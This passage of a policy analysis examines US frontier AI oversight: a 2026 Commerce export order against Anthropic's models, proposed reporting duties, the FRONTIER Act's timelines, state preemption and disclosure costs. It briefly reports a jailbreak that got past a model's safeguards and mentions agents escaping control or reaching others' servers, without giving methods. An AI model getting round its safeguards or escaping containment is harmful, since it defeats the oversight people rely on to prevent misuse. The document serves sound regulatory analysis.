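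Distillation is also a poor reason for an order as broad as this one. It requires a very large number of answers from the model, so the concern applies much more to a customer who sends millions of queries than to one who sends fifty a day. That concern could justify limits on heavy foreign users, or a duty to report them, without cutting off everyone else.

Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the answers themselves may be controlled technology. Instructions for attacking a computer system might be "information necessary" to use a cyber weapon, and the user does receive them. But most answers contain no such instructions, so on this theory a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter also restricted the models by name and did not mention particular answers.

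A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle part of the question by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports that it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

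The bill weakens the legal case for the June order, because Congress would not need to give BIS this power if BIS already had it. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had pressed Congress to pass the bill. The bill's sponsors were mainly concerned with Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad. Even if the bill becomes law, a court might still have to decide whether a model is a controlled item.

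The November 2026 chip rule addresses the same problem by controlling hardware. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule also requires a licence when remote access to advanced chips is used to train or supply models for companies in China and certain other countries. Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, BIS does not have to argue that a model's answer is an export. The rule does not support an order against users in Canada or France.

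The *Harvard Law Review* essay considers the Treasury's sanctions powers an even weaker legal basis. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### A lawsuit that ended without an answer

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers work in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the company sued the government in Washington on 23 June, asked a judge to set the order aside, and described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg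 that the government could do the same to OpenAI or any other company, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

A week later Lutnick withdrew the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the law firm that represented Legion, says that the case was dismissed after access returned. The headline it cites says that Legion dropped the suit. The legal question therefore remains open for the next company that receives such a letter.

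The question may stay open for some time. An 18-day order can badly damage a small business and still end before a court has considered it properly. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, did not join the suit. It was negotiating with Commerce almost daily and was already fighting the government in two other courts over a decision to blacklist it as a supplier. A developer in that position has good reason to settle quickly, even if it thinks it would win.

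### Would a standing duty to report have helped?

The case makes it harder to argue that export reporting should wait for a list, because the government imposed a prohibition without one. If reporting alone has to wait, officials can cut off a model before they have any right to a routine report about it, when the right to a report should come first.

That does not show that reports would have led to a better decision in June. Supporters of reporting can argue that better-informed officials would have acted earlier and more narrowly. Sceptics can argue that the problem appeared after launch, so no report filed before launch would have mentioned it. The table tests both claims against several possible duties, assuming that each was in force and that Anthropic learned of the weakness on launch day, the timing most favourable to the case for reporting.

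| Standing duty | Report due | What officials would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a large training run | Well before launch | That a large model was coming |
| Report of a dangerous capability within seven days of finding it | Before launch | That the underlying model was very good at hacking |
| Report on planned access | Before launch | Who would get Mythos 5, and that Anthropic could not sort Fable 5's users by nationality |
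| Report of a safeguard failure within 72 hours | By 12 June | What the method did, in writing |
| Report of a harmful incident within 15 days | Never, since nobody had reported any harm | Nothing |

The sceptics are right about the first two rows. A notice of the training run would have given officials less information than they already had. They knew that the model existed and was good at hacking, because they had tested Fable 5 and Anthropic had warned publicly about Mythos.

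The report on planned access is more promising. Lutnick's order targeted foreigners but also shut out Americans, because Anthropic could not tell the two apart. If the company had disclosed this in a filing before launch, officials would have known that an immediate order against foreign users would mean switching the model off. They could have asked Anthropic to build nationality checks in advance, or prepared an order aimed at Mythos 5 or at the heaviest foreign users. A list of Mythos 5's recipients would also have let Commerce exempt trusted partners on 12 June instead of two weeks later.

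However, officials could have learned all this by asking Anthropic one question, since they were in contact with the company before they sent the letter. Perhaps nobody asked what an order against foreigners would do, or perhaps officials knew and went ahead anyway. A standing report would help only in the first case.

A report of the safeguard failure might have improved the evidence. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence by 12 June. It later tested whether other models could find the same flaws, and several less capable ones could, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, blocking Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from Chinese military intelligence, which could already get it from a Chinese model.

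Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. Officials may also have worried less about the flaws in the report than about what else the same method could unlock. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agree that the safeguards are extraordinarily strong. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether these accounts conflict or describe different dates.

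A written description of the method would have let CAISI run the same comparison before Lutnick signed the order. But under a 72-hour deadline, the report could have reached officials on the day of the order, leaving no time for tests. Amazon, not Anthropic, found the weakness, and the reporting laws and bills so far generally put the duty on the developer, so the deadline would have started only when Anthropic heard about it. For this kind of problem, an address where outside researchers can send technical findings, with someone on duty to read them, might help more than a shorter deadline for developers.

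There is little reason to think that reporting would have produced an earlier response, because nobody is known to have found the weakness before launch and the government acted within three days of the launch. It is more plausible that reporting would have produced a narrower response, but only if the reports covered who can use a model and how the developer controls access, which few reporting laws require.

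The politics surrounding the order make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the case. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If the dispute influenced the order, better information about Fable 5 might not have changed it.

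### What later releases face

No published rule has replaced the June letters. At the July hearing, Kessler said the current framework was the president's order of 2 June, which provides for voluntary early access for the government. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company can still decline to take part, but it would do so knowing about the export order on Anthropic's models.

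OpenAI took part. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process" for future models, according to Mayer Brown. The wider release of GPT-5.6 Sol followed on 9 July. Anthropic kept its two-tier arrangement for the next versions, releasing Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports.

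Officials have more orderly options. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, it could publish a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, so that every developer would know what was controlled. Kessler seemed unenthusiastic about writing more rules, telling the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

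The closest thing to a standing reporting arrangement is Anthropic's promise to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards. The promise is voluntary, sets no deadline, and depends on what counts as significant, which the industry has never agreed on. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

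On Anthropic's account, the June method would have scored low on the first test because weaker models could do the same things. A legislature could use a scale like this to decide which safeguard failures developers must report, so that officials don't receive thousands of trivial reports. It should not let developers set the reporting level themselves. In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the same demonstration mattered. If developers had set the level, a company that honestly considered a jailbreak of its model minor would have had nothing to report.

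## Setting the start date and the transition period

The June export order bound Anthropic as soon as it arrived. Statutes usually allow more time. Under the frontier AI laws passed so far, the first main duties begin between three months and more than a year after enactment. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would delay some of its duties for a year.

### How long existing laws waited

| Law | Enacted | Main duties begin | Penalties available from | Lag to main duties | Changes of leading model in that time |
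|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 415 days | 8 or 9 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 94 days | 2 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Just over 12 months | 7 or 8 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Summer 2026 | 1 January 2027; further duties in 2028 | 1 January 2027 | About 7 months from passage | 4 |

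The Illinois legislature had already passed its bill when the first federal draft appeared on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act before the legislature had finished amending it, so companies have had the final wording for only about nine months. The EU's lag is shorter if counted from 1 August 2024, when the Act entered into force, but the Commission could not fine a model developer until 780 days after the Act's adoption.

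The last column uses a 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, which found that the most capable model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about seven times during a 12-month lag. This is only a rough guide, because the median does not show unusually long leads. Also, a form that covers any run above 10^26 FLOP does not go out of date when one company overtakes another.

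The main drawback of a long lag is that nobody has to file reports in the meantime. Belfield estimates that there are five to 20 frontier runs a year, so a duty to report runs would miss all five to 20 if it started after 12 months, and between one and five if it started after 94 days. A company with the fast cluster described earlier could complete nine 40-day runs, one after another, during a one-year transition.

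California gave companies three months to comply, which was short but workable, partly because the leading laboratories were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. New York and Illinois had less reason to wait, since they require much the same documents from much the same companies.

### What the months are for

Officials need time to write forms and explain them, but a long transition does not guarantee that companies get the explanation early. The European Commission published its guidelines for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, so developers had them for only the last 15 days of the 415-day transition. A draft in the spring would have helped them more than a later start date.

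An authority also needs a secure way to store the information it receives. A description of how a laboratory protects its weights would be valuable to a thief. The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to limit access to officials with a specific need to know, and a system that does this properly takes months to build and test. That justifies postponing only the sensitive questions, because a company's name, its telephone number and the fact that it has a large run under way are much less dangerous to hold.

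Somebody also has to read the reports. OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach went unread for almost 36 hours. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Secretary would appoint this official directly, which should avoid the months that Senate confirmation can take. Funding is less certain. The broader draft from June included $300 million over three years for CAISI, Commerce's testing body, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced includes no such sum, only a fee that covers the cost of registration.

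Companies need more time to prepare for some duties than for others. Reporting a planned training run takes little preparation, because an employee only has to copy a few figures from a budget. Reporting incidents within 72 hours takes more, because engineers must know what counts as an incident and whom to call at the weekend. An independent audit takes the longest, because the company has to find a competent auditor with no financial ties to it. If all these duties began on the same date, reports of planned runs would be delayed until companies were ready for audits.

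### Ways to shorten the wait

The quickest way to collect this information is a one-off survey. BIS sent one 88 days after President Biden's order, using powers it already had. A new statute could give Commerce 30 days to write to the developers it knows about and give them another 30 to answer. The survey would miss unknown developers and its results would soon be out of date, but officials could use the answers to improve the permanent form before anyone had to fill it in.

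Registration could also come early. The FRONTIER Act puts it near the end of its schedule, a year after enactment, although the registration statement contains little more than the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Commerce could therefore receive incident reports for six months before it had a register of the large companies that owed them. The delay makes more sense because, after the first year, a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. A duty to name a contact, without that prohibition, could begin within weeks.

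Large developers could start before small ones. They have compliance staff, and most have already written documents for California or the EU. The FRONTIER Act gives a company that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days to prepare, which is sensible for frameworks and audits. Companies should have to report incidents even before they qualify as large, because an escaped model can do the same damage whatever its developer's revenue.

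The EU let duties begin a year before fines. This lets officials see real filings and correct misunderstandings before fining anyone for them, but a company that doesn't intend to cooperate can ignore the duties for a year without being fined. A legislature could avoid this by penalising failure to report and deliberate falsehood from the first day, and honest mistakes only after a year. The FRONTIER Act already protects reasonable statements made in good faith in the public reports on new models. Otherwise it allows fines of up to $1 million a day, with no initial grace period.

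If a law requires companies to report how they made their models, it needs separate rules for existing models. The EU gave models already on the market until 2 August 2027, because a developer may struggle to reconstruct old records. If the leading model keeps changing every seven weeks, newer models will have overtaken the best of these about 15 times by then, so the exemption does little harm, though it rewards a company that hurries a release to beat the date. A law should not exempt older models from incident reporting, or exempt training runs already under way when it takes effect. The company knows the size of a run in progress and can report it as easily as a new one.

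Put together, these methods allow a schedule like this:

| Time after enactment | What begins |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Developers above the threshold name a contact and start reporting serious incidents by telephone or encrypted email |
| 60 days | Answers to the one-off survey fall due |
| 90 days | Developers give notice of planned runs and of runs under way |
| 180 days | The secure system opens, and detailed questions about security and testing begin |
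| 1 year | Full penalties apply; until then, only for silence or deliberate falsehood |

The intervals are based on judgement rather than a study. California's 94 days is the best evidence that companies could meet the third interval, but it comes from a different kind of duty. Agencies may well find the first two intervals harder to meet than companies do.

Each step should begin on its scheduled date even if officials have not finished the reporting form. The statute should list what companies must send until the form is ready. The reporting duty under CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyberattacks, could not begin until CISA issued a final rule, which it did more than a year late.

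### Voluntary promises as a bridge

Companies can start a voluntary arrangement on the day they agree to it, so it might cover the months before a law applies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

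The Accord is a weak substitute for a reporting duty because its commitments mainly concern how companies supervise themselves. If an auditor finds that a laboratory contains its agents badly, the government learns of it only if the company or the auditor has also agreed to tell officials. The Accord also doesn't cover developers that did not sign, and a signatory can change its mind when a report would be embarrassing, which is when officials would most want one.

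A company that appoints an auditor and a responsible board committee now will need less time to comply once a law passes, so legislators could reasonably shorten the transition period.

The EU's voluntary code of practice is a stronger interim measure because developers that refuse to sign it must still meet their legal duties in some other way. Under the American arrangements, including the order of 2 June on early access to new models, developers that decline to take part have no such duties, and there is no date on which compulsory rules will replace the arrangements.

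### When the FRONTIER Act's duties would start

The bill has several start dates. Based on the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the table shows when each would fall if the bill were signed just before this Congress ends or in mid-2027.

| Provision | Signed 20 December 2026 | Signed 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on state laws | 20 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Public report with each new model | 20 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
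| Report to law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 20 December 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Commerce's channel for incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | By 18 June 2027 | By 28 December 2027 |
| Safety framework, registration and auditor for existing large developers | 20 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| Outside assessment of the largest developers | A year after Commerce licenses the first assessor able to take the work | The same |

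The duty to report incidents has no separate start date. But companies must report through a channel that Commerce has 180 days to set up, so in practice the duty begins when the channel opens.

The duty in the last row begins only after Commerce licenses assessors, so companies do not have to hire assessors who do not yet exist. If Commerce licenses nobody, the duty never begins.

A year to prepare the framework is generous for companies that have published one in California since January 2026. They still need some of that time because Commerce has 180 days to write the minimum requirements, which leaves about six months to adapt. The bill does not extend the companies' deadline if Commerce is late, so they could have to comply before they know the detailed requirements.

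### What happens to state duties already running

Federal preemption means a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The usual argument for it is consistency. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those figures cover AI laws of every kind. The three state frontier laws have nearly the same definitions and differ more in their deadlines for reporting incidents.

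The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets. The June draft would have frozen a much wider range of state laws for three years. According to Trahan's office, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after its sponsors narrowed the clause.

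The clause has no delayed start, so it could leave a gap in reporting. If the president signed on 20 December, California's reporting duties would end after nearly 12 months, and those in New York and Illinois would never begin. Commerce might not open its incident channel until 18 June. Until then, a developer that lost control of a model would have to alert the police if someone's life was in immediate danger, but would have no federal channel for other incidents. California could also miss two of the quarterly summaries it now receives on internal-use risk. If Commerce missed its deadline by as much as CISA did, the gap would last nearly two years instead of six months.

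The loss would be greater for some duties than for others. California would give up few incident reports, because it defines an incident so narrowly that its officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell outside the definition. Companies would still have to publish a report on new models, since that federal duty starts at once. They would probably leave their safety frameworks on their websites, but for up to a year no American law would require large developers to follow them.

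States might argue that the word "new" protects laws they passed before the federal one. That reading would leave no gap, but it would provide little of the uniformity the sponsors want, and the sponsors' own summary suggests that those earlier laws aren't protected. Some companies might stop filing until a court decided the question.

State officials could also go without incident reports for longer than federal officials. The states' own reports could stop on the day the bill is signed. The bill lets state attorneys general opt in to receive copies of the federal reports under regulations that Commerce "may" write, but it sets no date by which those copies must start to arrive.

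The bill would permanently bar states from requiring disclosure of information about a model's training where it relates to catastrophic risk. A state therefore probably could not demand advance notice of large training runs, although the FRONTIER Act does not require such notice either.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wants Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. Congress could do this with one sentence that ends each state duty on the day the corresponding federal duty starts to operate. Companies would not have to file the same report twice, and delays at Commerce would no longer create a gap between the state and federal duties.

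Representative Trahan's revision of 19 November would instead set a federal floor, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in place. Her office had released only a section-by-section summary by 29 November, so the new start dates are unknown.

A floor alone would not close the gap. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and the July bill gives them 72 hours. If a court compared the two texts, California's duty would be weaker and would end before the federal channel opened. California's duty would survive if the court compared only the duties in force that day, because it would be the only one. The revised bill should specify which comparison applies and who makes it.

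The administration has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that would treat some of them as preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Neither replaces state reporting duties with a federal one, so a successful lawsuit could leave a gap in reporting with no set end date.

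Federal pressure can delay state duties even without a ruling. In February the White House called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate after clearing a House committee without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its author, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it next session. At a panel on 1 December he objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

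### Prospects before and after 3 January 2027

Congress had not passed any of these bills by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans still wanted to pass the summer text before the new Congress convenes on 3 January.

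That leaves very little time, and the bill's two main authors no longer agree on it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Besides the federal floor, her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI to develop the next AI largely without people (recursive self-improvement). Trahan has reason to wait, because her party will control both chambers in January.

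Ted Lieu wants his AI Kill Switch Act passed before then, and told Bloomberg Government that "it can be done in a lame duck session". The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write rules, half the time the FRONTIER Act gives Commerce. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, with its own federal floor. AI provisions are more likely to pass in the year-end defence bill, but the ones that Lau and colleagues describe concern chip exports.

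Bills that don't pass by 3 January will have to be reintroduced. The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

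The effect of federal preemption depends on when the bill is signed. A bill signed in December would stop New York's and Illinois's duties before they began. One signed next July would displace three working state systems, each with staff and six months or more of filings, so it would be more important to have the federal system running first. Until a federal start date is firm enough to plan around, a large developer planning a model for 2027 should prepare for the three state laws and the EU's.

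## Limiting the costs of early reporting and reviewing the rule

Companies pay for a reporting duty from the day it begins, while any benefit comes later. If a legislature imposes the duty before anybody knows how useful the reports will be, it should keep compliance cheap and decide in advance what would make it change or end the duty.

### Hours of work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that its 2024 proposal would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered. If 15 companies filed, the top of BIS's range, each would spend about 333 hours, or two months of one employee's time. At an illustrative $150 an hour, the 5,000 hours would cost $750,000 a year, far below the $10 million assumed in the earlier break-even calculation. BIS gave no breakdown of its estimate, and because the rule never took effect, there are no records of actual hours to compare it with.

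The figure does not apply to broader duties such as yearly audits. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its draft AI Act would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, but that draft did not yet cover general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act's backers say in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to AI spending spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". That is true of the audits, but every developer above the compute threshold would still have to report incidents, whatever it spends.

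Reporting wastes effort when companies must send the same facts to several authorities in different formats, or when the questionnaire keeps growing without changing officials' decisions. A law can limit duplication by letting companies submit a copy of a notice they filed elsewhere. It can expose needless growth in the questionnaire by requiring the agency to publish the hours companies actually spend on reporting.

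### Secrets in government files

The reports that Kolt and colleagues propose would include information a thief would want, such as the location of the data centres used for training and known flaws in the developer's software. A leak may go unnoticed until a competitor seems to know the date of a training run. An earlier warning sign is that companies start giving vague answers.

Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different information to different recipients. Details of how a company builds its models would go only to the government, and officials outside the relevant agency might not see evidence of a dangerous ability. A law could go further and leave the most sensitive documents with the company. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read material on the premises, and officials could work under the same limits. They could not then compare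 companies' documents side by side, so this approach suits security plans better than incident reports.

Legal protection against disclosure also varies. The Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on in 2024, forbids publication unless the president finds that secrecy would harm national defence. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act expressly exempts the outside assessments of the largest developers from freedom of information requests, but not incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk. The general exemption for confidential business information would probably cover much of that material, but companies would have to trust an agency, and perhaps a judge, to apply it. Congress could remove this doubt by adding a one-sentence express exemption.

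The bill requires developers who redact their public reports to describe what kind of information they removed and why, keep the original for five years, and send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This stops companies from using trade secret claims to hide information from officials, but it also puts every large developer's secrets in the same office.

### Reports that nobody can read

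An office that cannot understand the reports it receives will ask few follow-up questions and be slow to ask them. Kolt and colleagues want recipients to have secure storage, technical skill, the means to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially.

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, and the European Commission planned for its new AI Office to have more than 140 staff in five units, one of them for AI safety. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that, in June 2026, Congress had still not formally authorised the institute's successor, CAISI. That month's draft bill would have done so and provided the funding that the FRONTIER Act left out.

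*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the later bill creates the Under Secretary's office in a single line among its definitions. The bill also drops the June draft's power to pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The new office would have to write three sets of regulations and open two confidential reporting channels within 180 days. The post's prediction of an "unprepared, underpowered office" is one commentator's opinion, but readers can easily confirm from the bill that these provisions are missing.

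A narrow duty needs surprisingly few readers. Suppose an office receives 20 notices of training runs, 60 quarterly summaries and 40 incident reports in a year, and two specialists spend three days on each. That makes

120 reports × 6 working days = 720 working days,

or between three and four full-time specialists. If a loose definition of "incident" brings in 2,000 reports instead, the same care takes about 55 people. An office with a handful of experts can therefore do the job if the legislature defines incidents tightly, but it must be able to pay enough to hire those experts.

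### Tests not run and memos not written

Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Officials would then see fewer alarming results and might conclude that models had become safer. Officials should be suspicious if outside testers keep finding problems that the developer never reported.

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum set of tests, so that a company cannot avoid a report by choosing not to test. Kolt and colleagues also propose safe harbours, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. The protection should cover only the act of reporting, so that companies can still be sued for the underlying conduct. Otherwise, a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it promptly.

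Employees can fill gaps in a sparse record if they are protected from retaliation. California's law protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report incidents through its channel, but it has no whistleblower protections, so an engineer could lose their job for doing so.

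### When a register becomes a licence

Registration under the FRONTIER Act is close to licensing, because large developers could not operate without a current disclosure statement. But the bill lists what the statement must contain and gives the Under Secretary no grounds for refusing a complete one.

Pressure to turn reporting into licensing would show in how officials handle filings before any change in the law. They might repeatedly return filings as incomplete, or suggest that a company wait until they had finished reading. A statute can prevent this by making a filing effective on receipt and letting the company proceed while it corrects mistakes. Officials could still use other powers, as Commerce did with export law in June 2026, but they would have to do so openly.

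### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Opponents of disclosure laws argue that requiring a company to write a risk assessment forces it to state an opinion on a disputed subject. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court for the western states give this argument some support.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. California had promised to keep those assessments confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment could apply even to statements that only the government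 would read.

The usual reply relies on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that allows the government to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Companies also routinely report their taxes and workplace injuries. The amount of computation in a training run and when an agent reached someone else's server are facts of the same kind. Both 2024 cases also concerned companies' views on what people should be able to say or see online, and a report on computer security doesn't involve those views.

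This reply is convincing for notices of training runs and for most of an incident report. It is weaker for an assessment of catastrophic risk, because that is a forecast on which experts disagree. A drafter can lower the legal risk by asking companies for test methods and results instead of a conclusion about danger, and by having them report to an agency instead of to the public.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws could remain in force even if a court struck down the Act's own reporting duties. Developers might then not have to report to either the federal government or the states.

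### Questions, then tests, then restrictions

The steps officials may take after reading a report should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much each step costs. The earlier break-even calculation applies to each step, so the probability of the harm must be greater than the step's cost divided by the loss it would prevent.

This illustrative example assumes a harm of $10 billion that each step would prevent if the danger were real. Asking the developer some questions costs perhaps $10,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of danger is enough to justify it. A $1 million outside test requires a chance of one in 10,000. A 45-day suspension of a model that earns $10 billion a year costs about $1.2 billion in revenue, so the probability has to be about 12%.

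The order of the steps is more reliable than the numbers, because nobody can measure a chance of one in a million and lost revenue is only a rough guide to the harm a suspension does to society. A legislature could let officials ask questions about anything in a report, require a test when specific facts give reasonable grounds for suspicion, and restrict a model for a short time on substantial evidence. For a longer restriction, officials could have to show that the danger is more likely than not. The standard would be higher because officials can misread evidence or use it as a pretext. Someone worried about catastrophes will object that 50% is too high for a disaster that justified action at 12%, but officials could still issue a short order on weaker evidence while they investigate.

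The FRONTIER Act follows part of this pattern:

| Step | Standard in the bill | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary requires an extra assessment of one of the largest developers | "Necessary" to check earlier findings, corrections or a change in risk | None |
| Outside verifier refers a model to the Secretary of Commerce | Verifier determines that safeguards fall short and that catastrophic risk is imminent | Referral within 72 hours |
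| Secretary issues a provisional order restricting or suspending the model | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days |
| Secretary issues a final order | Written finding, with facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable on a new finding |

The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Until the order becomes final, courts can hear only constitutional claims against it. A short order like the one on Anthropic could therefore end without court review.

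The bill's standard is broader than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if the harm would take ten years to arrive. If the sponsors want "imminent" to describe the harm, the definition should refer to when the harm is likely to happen.

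Assessors can recommend corrections, and developers must respond in writing, but officials can order those corrections only if they can justify an emergency order. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have tools for closing gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* counts it as a strength that Commerce would intervene only at the last stage. A modest addition would let officials order a specific correction when two assessors agree it is needed. The developer could keep running the model in the meantime.

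### Promises made before the test

In an if-then commitment, a developer decides how it will respond to a test result before the result is known. The developer promises that if a model shows a certain ability, certain safeguards will be in place before the developer uses or releases the model. Anthropic applied extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a policy of this type.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish the risk thresholds they use, test their models against them, review the results when deciding whether to use or release a model, and comply with the published document. But a developer would have 30 days after making a major change to the document to publish its reasons, so it could loosen a threshold the week before a release and explain later. Congress should require the explanation before a weaker threshold takes effect, but let stricter ones apply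 immediately.

The main objection to fixing such standards in law is that nobody knows enough to write them. A test that looks demanding when a legislature votes may be useless two years later, because ordinary models pass it or developers have trained for it. Schuett and colleagues think regulators have limited expertise and are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. They would start with broad principles and close supervision, then add specific rules as knowledge improves. They acknowledge that principles give companies less certainty and cost more to enforce, which is a problem for an office without a budget.

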